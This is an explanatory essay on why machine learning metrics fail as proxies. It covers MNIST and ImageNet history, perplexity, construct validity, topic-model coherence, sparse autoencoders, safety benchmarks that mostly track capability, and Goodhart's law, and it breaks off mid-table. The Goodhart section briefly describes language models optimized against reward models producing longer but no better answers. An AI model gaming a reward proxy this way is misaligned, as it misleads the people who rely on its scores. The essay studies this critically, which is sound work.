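# Why it is hard to choose metrics and sub-goals for machine learning research

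## What is measured in machine learning research, and at what level

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples to make predictions, rather than following rules that a person wrote by hand. Research in the field proceeds mostly by comparison. A researcher changes how a program learns, runs the new version on a fixed task, and checks whether it scores better than earlier versions. If it does, other researchers copy the change and try to improve on it. Such a score is usually called a metric, which is a number that a fixed procedure computes and that researchers use to compare models, methods or whole research efforts.

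Researchers often have a target, something they want to know or achieve, that is much broader than anything a fixed procedure can compute. They may want to know whether a system is capable in general, or whether a neglected method would overtake today's methods with the same funding. A proxy is a metric that stands in for a target that researchers can't measure directly, or can't measure soon enough to act on. Nearly every metric in the field is a proxy, and how closely these metrics match their targets varies a great deal.

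### One small example

MNIST, for example, is a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits that became famous after a 1998 paper. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reports that it has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. During training, the program receives each image with its correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. A program could fit the labels perfectly by memorising them, so researchers hold back the test images and count the mistakes on those. The count isn't very informative unless the two sets resemble each other. In the original data, US Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits, so MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again.

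A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to rank systems. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal ranking of systems tested on MNIST on his personal website. In February 1999, a linear classifier on that list, which does little more than weight each pixel and add up the results, had an error rate of 12.0%, or 1,200 wrong digits. LeNet-5, a neural network (a program built from layers of simple adjustable units), had an error rate of 0.95%, or 95 wrong digits.

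The linear classifier is the baseline in this comparison, meaning the existing method that a new one has to beat. The choice of baseline strongly affects how large an improvement appears. A small two-layer network on the same list erred on 4.7% of the digits. This is far better than the linear classifier's 12.0%, but barely better than the 5.0% of nearest-neighbour matching, which finds the most similar training images and copies their label. When slanted digits were straightened beforehand, nearest-neighbour matching improved to 2.4%, better than the network had done without straightening. With straightened digits, the network reached 1.6%.

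Current methods classify about 99.87% of the test images correctly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of benchmarking. That leaves about 13 mistakes, so the benchmark no longer shows which of the good methods are better.

### Loss and perplexity

The dominant systems today are language models: large neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, a stage known as pretraining, and then go through further training. The basic metric of pretraining is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N words w₁, w₂, … w_N, where p stands for the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next, the formula is

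L = −(1/N) × [ ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(w_N | w₁ … w_N−1) ]

and perplexity is its exponential:

PPL = e^L

Suppose the text is "The dog barked", and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the opening word, "dog" 0.05 after "The", and "barked" 0.1 after "The dog". The negative logarithms are 1.609, 2.996 and 2.303. They add up to 6.908, and division by three gives a loss of 2.303. The perplexity is e^2.303, which is 10. In other words, the average uncertainty equals that of a pick among ten equally likely words. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. (Real models predict tokens, which are often fragments of words, so perplexities are only comparable between models when the text and the unit of counting are the same.)

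If further training raises the probability of "barked" from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss falls to 2.071 and the perplexity to 7.9. But the number of correct first guesses does not change if the model still gives another word, such as "was", a probability of 0.3. The loss reflects improvements too small to change any answer, which is a large part of its appeal to developers. How much a lower loss shows about a model's usefulness is disputed.

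### Four levels of measurement

Loss and benchmark scores describe a single model. Researchers also make claims about methods, and sometimes about entire approaches to machine learning, and measuring these takes longer.

| Level | Example of a reading | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a model | Perplexity falls from 10 to 7.9 | Seconds, at each training step |
| Benchmark scores of a model | 95 errors on 10,000 digits | Minutes to hours |
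| Efficiency of a method across models | The new method needs half the computing power for the same loss, at five model sizes | Weeks to months |
| Promise of a paradigm | Neural networks overtake rival approaches | Years to decades |

The waiting times are approximate, but there are practical reasons for their order. Training software has to compute the loss at every step anyway, so one run produces thousands of readings without extra work. A benchmark score requires a working model and a run through the test, which is still quick on modern hardware. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine learning research, gives an agent eight high-end processors and twelve hours to improve the metrics of a given task. The agent designs an experiment, runs it, checks the result on training or validation data, and repeats the process until time runs out. The human operator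 runs the final evaluation only after that, on test data that the agent never had.

A claim about a method takes more computation to check than a claim about a single model. To test whether a new training algorithm is twice as efficient as an old one, researchers have to train models of several sizes with each algorithm and compare the two curves. With five sizes, a single comparison takes ten training runs, not counting repeats or the runs needed to tune each algorithm's settings. Researchers often summarise such curves in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and computing power.

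Researchers have no agreed procedure for judging how promising a whole approach is, and reaching a verdict can take a long time. On the 1999 MNIST list, the best neural network had an error of 0.7% and the best support vector machine, a rival technique with a tidier mathematical theory, had 0.8%, a difference of ten digits out of ten thousand. In the early 2000s, methods from the support vector family led for a time. *Datasets* gives the close results on digit recognition as one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Neural networks proved clearly superior only on later, larger benchmarks, and even then the field was slow to recognise it. The digit scores were accurate, but because both techniques were nearly perfect on an easy task, the scores gave almost no information about which would do better on a hard one.

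### How automatic scoring became the norm

Fields that relied on promises and demonstrations had a credibility problem long before this. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories advised the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the field lost most of its funding. In a letter published three years later, Pierce accused speech recognition research of attracting money through glamour and deceit.

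Two decades later, during another AI funding winter, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, had a way to make such research fundable again. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech datasets, and graded the teams in a 1986 programme by their results on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, about five hours of speech, and was already split into training and test data. This arrangement, in which everyone gets the same data, task and scoring rule and the scores are public, became known as the common task method. Kenneth Church, a language researcher quoted in *Datasets*, called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also noticed that researchers who had at first objected to a test twice a year soon began to test themselves every hour.

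Benchmarking began as a tool for funders, but researchers came to use it in their own work. In 1987 a graduate student, David Aha, began distributing a collection of datasets from the University of California, Irvine, and researchers adopted it quickly because it let them compare results on the same tasks. The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings, drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, treat the prize as the point at which competition became an established goal of benchmarking for the research community.

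ImageNet came next, a database of labelled photographs that about 49,000 online workers helped to sort. The annual contest built on it ran from 2010 to 2017, and its best-known version had 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet won by a clear margin, and industry funding followed. Benjamin Recht (2026) says in *Benchmarking Culture* that the field uses neural networks today because of the ImageNet contest, though he concedes that this explanation relies a little too much on a single cause.

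### The case for the system

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho makes perhaps the most ambitious argument for this way of working. He credits the fast progress of AI to three habits that matured together: researchers share their data, they share code that others can rerun exactly, and they compete on challenge problems with a public ranking. Donoho uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for the situation where all three are present and take almost no effort. Then anyone can rerun a new result within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and try to post a better score.

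The cycle in which researchers build on one another's results depends on shared data, shared code and a defined task with a score, and it breaks if any one of them is missing. The Netflix Prize had data and a ranking, but teams did not generally share code, so others could not build on the winning methods. Much clinical research shares its algorithms but keeps patient data private. Exploratory data analysis can share both data and code but still lack a defined task, which leaves a stranger with no particular reason to rerun it. In Donoho's account, a single number provides that reason by giving many people the same goal.

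Donoho goes further and doubts that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was essential. In Donoho's view, other architectures could have produced the same jump in the 2012 contest, and if one of them had won, investment would have gone there and led to similar improvements. We can't test this. Donoho's essay also contains a rival explanation, the growth of the world's computing budget, which it puts at perhaps 10,000-fold since the start of the smartphone era. Machine learning got open competition and cheap computing at about the same time, and we can't tell from its history alone how much each contributed. But if Donoho is even partly right, a win on a benchmark can determine which approach gets developed, as well as show which one is ahead.

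Machine learning researchers have always designed and experimented as they liked, and the benchmark is the only thing that keeps them in check, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the institute, finds this puzzling because, by the rules of statistics, the check should fail. Textbooks advise researchers to lock the test data away and use it once, but researchers run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets, and each result influences the next attempt.

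*Datasets*, which Hardt co-wrote, finds part of an answer in an experiment by Recht and three colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, and the drop equalled about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed. The main architectures of the ImageNet years also rank in the same order on ImageNot, a later dataset of noisy web images that shares little with ImageNet apart from its size. So a model's accuracy score is a poor guide to anything outside the benchmark, but model rankings carry over surprisingly well to other datasets.

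That is good evidence for image classifiers that all learned from the same training data. It applies less to current models, which train on vast and often undisclosed collections of text. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt himself considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* argues that critics and defenders are both right, since they want different things from the same number. This seems correct as far as it goes, because a researcher who needs to know which of two similar models is better can tolerate defects that would invalidate a claim about what a model can do in a hospital.

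### Climbing hills, and changing them

Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, agrees with Donoho that the culture of frictionless reproducibility is the primary driver of progress in machine learning. Recht compares it to distributed optimization, in which many searchers work on one problem at once and share what they find. *Benchmarking Culture* adds that once people have declared their expectations and metrics, "everything becomes optimization". Recht admires the honesty of this but also sees its limits. People judge coding agents by their own experience and by what they will pay, and Recht expects no leaderboard to settle how good the agents are.

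The simplest kind of optimization is hill climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. It works when small steps in the right direction produce small, measurable gains. A field that advances this way will tend to choose goals that allow such gains and neglect others, however important they are.

Recent work with AI agents gives some idea of when simple hill climbing is enough. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. A plain hill climber did about as well as the best of the more elaborate agents, which explored a tree of alternatives, and both did much better than the other four. The paper's explanation is that hill climbing works well where improvements lie close together, while searches that keep several lines open have a better chance where improvements are rare. Since every task started from a recognised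 baseline, the result is mainly evidence about improving known methods.

"Hill climbing" has become office slang in San Francisco, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon Valley loves jargon—and ‘hill-climbing’ is its favorite new phrase*. The article also reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wondered on a July podcast whether hill climbing is all that AI still needs, or whether it will take "one or two more big breakthroughs".

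The usual vocabulary for breakthroughs of that size comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, consists of the methods a scientific community shares at a given time, the problems it considers worth solving, and the model solutions that teach newcomers what good work looks like. Most research is "normal science", which solves puzzles that the paradigm sets. Now and then the unsolved puzzles pile up and the community moves to another paradigm. The current paradigm in machine learning is the large neural network that learns from text and then receives further training. Standards of success are also part of a paradigm, which makes it harder to evaluate a rival paradigm using the current one's metrics.

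## Whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure

Suppose a teacher measures how well pupils read by timing each one reading a page aloud. If the times are nearly the same the next day, the measurement is reliable. If the pupils rank in the same order on other pages, the result also transfers to new material. But some pupils read aloud fluently and understand very little. If the teacher wanted to measure comprehension, timing them was the wrong method, and repeating the test or adding pages would not reveal the problem.

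Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the concept that its users say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) draws on Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who held that the problem arises whenever a test stands for a quality that can't be measured directly. It also uses a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that divides measurement into four stages: people start with a loose background concept, choose one precise version of it, build an instrument for that version, and take measurements. An engineer who asks about a model's "mathematical ability" may want to know how accurate it will be in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. One test is unlikely to serve both purposes, and nobody can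 check whether a test works until they have said which meaning they intend.

Most targets in machine learning research, including reasoning, safety and the promise of a method, are constructs of this kind. Researchers have good statistical tools for reliability and can check transfer by running their models on another dataset, but they have no comparable routine check for validity.

### The objection to general benchmarks

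*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that benchmarks of "general" vision or language ability are absurd, because any dataset is specific and finite and comes from a particular place. The paper compares them to a museum that Grover visits in the Sesame Street book from which it takes its title. The museum supposedly holds everything in the world, but it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

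ImageNet and GLUE are two examples of benchmarks that may not measure what they are meant to measure. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of English language tasks from 2018. Its creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks don't systematically cover the skills that understanding language requires, such as handling negation. ImageNet's geographic coverage is also uneven. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images with a known location came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

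Averages over many tasks are also hard to interpret, a point Raji and colleagues take from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. These percentages mean different things, so their average has no clear meaning. Companies still base very broad claims on such averages. In January 2021, Microsoft described a model that beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as a milestone toward general AI.

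Raji and colleagues don't think larger benchmarks would help, because no finite set of tasks can cover everything a broad ability involves. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, narrow tasks and study broad abilities by other means, such as systematically designed test items, analysis of a system's errors, and ablation. In ablation, researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributed.

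The argument from finiteness seems too strong to me as a general principle of measurement if it relies only on a benchmark being finite. An opinion poll covers about a thousand people and can still be informative about a country because of the way pollsters draw the sample. The more damaging part of the critique is therefore the history of GLUE, whose creators did not derive the tasks from any account of what language understanding consists of.

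### From a score to a claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives a more constructive treatment, which borrows its method from educational testing. Validity, on this account, belongs to the conclusions that people draw from a score. A measurement M of a set of models F supports an inference I only with the help of additional assumptions A:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Researchers should state the inference they want to make and the assumptions it depends on. They should then collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The paper breaks the usual inferences into five steps, and a broad conclusion needs several of them.

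| Step | What it concludes | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The result holds for new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the models, randomly drawn and numerous |
| Extrapolation | The result holds on other benchmarks for the same task | Results are stable across datasets, and different metrics agree |
| Conceptualization | The result holds for the task itself | The problem, the data and the metric represent the task |
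| Predictability | The best score so far is close to the best possible | The models are diverse, the dataset is large, and it contains the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule is useful, fair and free of harmful side effects |

The transfer of results belongs to the second row, and construct validity in the narrow sense mostly to the third. ImageNet does reasonably well on the first row but has some odd defects on the third. Each image carries a single label, although one study estimated that about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. To compensate, the contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore get full marks, while two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier,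 a mailbox and a street sign get none, even if all five are also in the picture.

Low scores need the same care. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Life outcomes may be unpredictable, but it is also possible that the survey missed relevant facts or that the sample was too small. Researchers need to rule out similar explanations before dismissing an unconventional method because of its poor scores.

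### What 445 benchmarks have in common

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on language models to find out how often the people who build benchmarks deal with these questions. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, almost all from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

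They split every benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to solve word problems from grade-school mathematics, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the solution. Validity can fail at any of the joints between these parts:

- 78.2% of the articles defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Taken together, this means that roughly six in ten benchmarks had a disputed definition or none.
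- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all of their test items from whatever data was easily available.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

Convenient data can distort a result in ways that are easy to overlook. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on such problems doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

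The percentages are probably less exact than they look. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also records what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued that it was. To find out whether a metric misses its target, researchers have to compare it with independent evidence about that target.

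### Topic models: two metrics in a row

Topic modeling was one of the first areas where researchers thoroughly checked whether a metric measured what it was meant to measure. A topic model sorts a large collection of documents by theme without any labels. It produces a set of topics, each a list of words with probabilities, and treats every document as a mixture of topics. Historians and political scientists use these models to get an overview of collections too large to read.

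For years, developers compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it has not seen. The loss of a language model is based on the same idea. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) asked whether the models that predicted best also produced topics that people could understand. They trained three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, holding back a fifth of the documents for testing.

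The human evaluation used a new task called word intrusion. Online workers saw the five most probable words of a topic, mixed with one word from elsewhere, and had to find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", "apple" is easy to spot because the other words are all animals. If the topic is incoherent, people can only guess. Eight workers saw each item, and the score was the share who found the intruder. In a second task, workers saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and had to pick out the one topic that did not belong to the document.

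The correlated topic model, the most elaborate of the three, generally predicted unseen documents best but did worst with the human judges on both tasks. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with less interpretable topics, possibly because finer topics help prediction but are harder for people to tell apart. The experiment shows that likelihood was a bad way to choose a model for readers. It doesn't show that better prediction always harms interpretability, because the differences in likelihood were small and the correlated model did not lead in every comparison.

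Developers then looked for an automatic metric that agreed with people, and settled on one that checks how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large reference collection. For two words a and b, the normalized pointwise mutual information is

NPMI(a, b) = ln[ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] / −ln P(a, b)

where P(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text. Suppose each word appears in 1% of such stretches. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of them, and the NPMI would be 0. If they appear together in 0.1%, it is 2.303 / 6.908, or about 0.33. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

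A 2014 study found that this metric correlated with human judgements, at least for the topic models of the time. Researchers later began building topic models with neural networks. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none had tested this systematically with people.

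Hoyle and colleagues ran the missing test with one classical topic model and two neural ones. They gave each model the same number of tuning attempts and recruited at least 15 workers per topic. A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, the automatic metric. Workers also did better at word intrusion with D-VAE's topics, but they gave the classical model's topics better ratings. NPMI favoured obscure topics. Workers knew most of the words only 70% of the time for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from stock listings, such as "otc", "qtr" and "9mo", and had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. Another, with words like "medicare", "hospitals" and "uninsured", had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8.

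They also estimated how often the metric would find a significant difference between two sets of topics where people saw no meaningful one. Even for the best variants this happened about a fifth of the time. (The human tests had weaknesses too. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic that contained "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", although this is a perfectly sensible topic for a newspaper that prints property listings.)

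NPMI still correlated positively with human judgement, but researchers had validated it on one kind of model and then used it on another. Neural models often build on word representations that are mathematically close to NPMI, which may let them score well without being more useful to readers. Comparing any established approach with a very different one carries the same risk, because the evidence for the metric usually comes from the established approach.

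### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, has run into a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It turns each activity vector x into a long list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. A typical training objective is

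L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept that a person can recognise, but neither term measures whether it does.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight metrics. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, scored slightly worse on those measures but was much better at keeping different concepts apart.

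In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of how well different classifiers detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year it argued for judging interpretability research by proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks with checkable results that stand in for a larger goal. Proxy tasks are an improvement on reconstruction error, but they also need validation, because a method can be excellent at flagging harmful requests without helping to explain why a model answers as it does.

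### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A metric can also fail because it measures something researchers already measure under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected this of many AI safety benchmarks. They use their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a capability score. They put the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score stood for a safer model. The correlation they used is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

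| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognition of moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Absence of social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Absence of dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

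For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By that standard, the first three benchmarks in the table are hardly distinguishable from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of about half the safety benchmarks they examined.

Their clearest example concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common metric for it is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For a model that is right with frequency a when it states confidence c, the score splits into two parts:

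Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Only the first part of the Brier score concerns calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.955, compared with 0.201 for a metric based on the first part alone. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, since accuracy then stays roughly the same.

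A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case a valid measure of truthfulness would rise with capability. Ren and colleagues reasonably answer that safety researchers should then work on problems that scaling won't solve. That answer addresses where effort is useful, but not what the benchmark measures. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but their data don't support this, because they tested benchmarks, and a theory may be sound even if its current benchmarks are poor.

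More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are labelled with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They applied two ideas from the social sciences, that tests of the same concept should agree with one another (convergent validity) and that they should agree less with tests of other concepts (discriminant validity).

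Safety benchmarks often failed the first requirement. Those for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content frequently ranked the models in unrelated or opposite orders. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as much as with other reasoning tests, so the two kinds of test may not measure different things. The form of the test also mattered a great deal, since benchmarks graded by a language model resembled each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept did.

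BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

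Safety tests may also agree only weakly even if each is valid, because "bias" may cover several unrelated properties that each deserve their own test. The paper acknowledges this, and also that it did not control for general ability before comparing concepts. Its main results held for models from before and after October 2024, so they are unlikely to be specific to one generation of models.

### When the ranking is right and the score is wrong

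Even if nearly all of these criticisms are right, benchmarks can be defended on the grounds that researchers seldom need the scores themselves, only the ranking of the methods. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) supports this defence. It rebuilt the ImageNet test set, and on one version of the new set, none of the thirteen best models moved by more than one place in the ranking.

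But those models had all learned from ImageNet, and the new images came from the same source and categories. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained models on images from a different source and in different categories. They took captioned images from a web collection of more than five billion, and chose as categories 1,000 nouns that ImageNet does not use, with 1,000 training images for each. They used a language model to select the images by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, and many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a neural network could tell which one an image came from with 97.0% accuracy.

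They then trained nine well-known architectures on ImageNot from scratch, starting with AlexNet. They knew which ranking to expect, so they might have kept adjusting a model until its rank matched. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs for each architecture in advance and widened the search only if a model failed to train at all.

The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was much lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains were almost identical. On both datasets, the best model was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet. A line fitted to these relative accuracies had a slope of 1.01, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt infer that a different large dataset could have led the field to the same architectures, and that a benchmark may not even need clean labels.

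This is strong evidence, and it answers the part of Raji and colleagues' critique about arbitrary categories. Dog breeds were an arbitrary choice, but that choice did not affect how these architectures ranked. However, all nine are neural networks chosen for their influence, which they owed largely to ImageNet. A method that did badly on ImageNet in 2013 but would have done well on ImageNot could not have appeared in the comparison, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what a different benchmark might have revealed.

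The comparison also tests transfer, but only between two datasets that both measure how well a program names what is in a picture, so agreement between them can't show whether naming pictures is a good proxy for anything else. When the metric measured a different kind of thing from the target, rankings were no more reliable than scores. Desai and colleagues compared only rankings and still found that safety tests with the same label disagreed. Researchers also used held-out likelihood to rank topic models, but a historian who relied on that ranking would often have chosen the model whose topics made the least sense to readers.

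## What happens to a metric once researchers compete on it

A metric can be a good guide to its target when researchers adopt it and a poor one a few years later, because in the meantime people have worked on raising the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. A statistical regularity, Goodhart wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim for, not the thing that the number stands for.)

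Machine learning relies on competition over metrics, so the field would be in serious trouble if this always happened. The damage from competition depends on how the metric diverges from the target and how hard researchers optimize the metric.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

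Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Picking the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score, and this happens with any inexact metric. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, language model developers use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the version of the model to release. If several versions are equally good, the one with the highest score wins by luck, and its score overstates how good it is.

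Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which people checked it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. NPMI, the automatic score for topic models, is an example from research. Researchers had validated it on classical models, but it proved misleading on neural ones.

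In causal Goodhart, people act on something that correlates with the target but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length and reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. If the reward model learns to favour length, selecting for its score produces longer answers that are no better.

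Adversarial Goodhart requires other people who exploit a metric for goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras for the money. A company that wants a high rank for publicity can exploit a leaderboard in a similar way if it can submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

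### Picking the best of a hundred

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Let the metric M be the sum of the target G and an error e:

M = G + e

Suppose researchers have 100 candidate methods, and that G and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. To find out how much of this is real, we need the average G of a candidate with a given score m:

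E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)) = m / 2

The winner's expected G is therefore only about 1.77, which is half of its score, and the other half is luck. Researchers who could see G directly would find a candidate with a G of 2.51.

| Candidates | Winner's expected M | Winner's expected G | Expected G if researchers could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
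| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, but picking by M is still better than picking at random. A random pick has an expected G of 0, while picking by M achieves 71% of what picking by G would, however many candidates there are. M is much worse at distinguishing between the top candidates. Its correlation with G is 0.71 across all candidates, but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. A leaderboard can therefore be quite informative as a whole but provide little information about the order of its top entries.

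Retesting the winner on fresh data, with an independent error, would give an average score of 1.77 and remove the exaggeration. Without a retest, new methods are at a disadvantage. Suppose someone proposes a method with a G of 2.5 and tests it once. Its expected score is 2.5, about a point below the established winner's 3.55, even though the new method is better by about 0.7.

### Why the tails of the error matter

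These results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with other distributions, the outcome depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and researchers keep only the candidates whose score exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 5, a perfect candidate (G = 1) needs an error above 4, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error above 5. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect candidate is to exceed the threshold than the worthless one.

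| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
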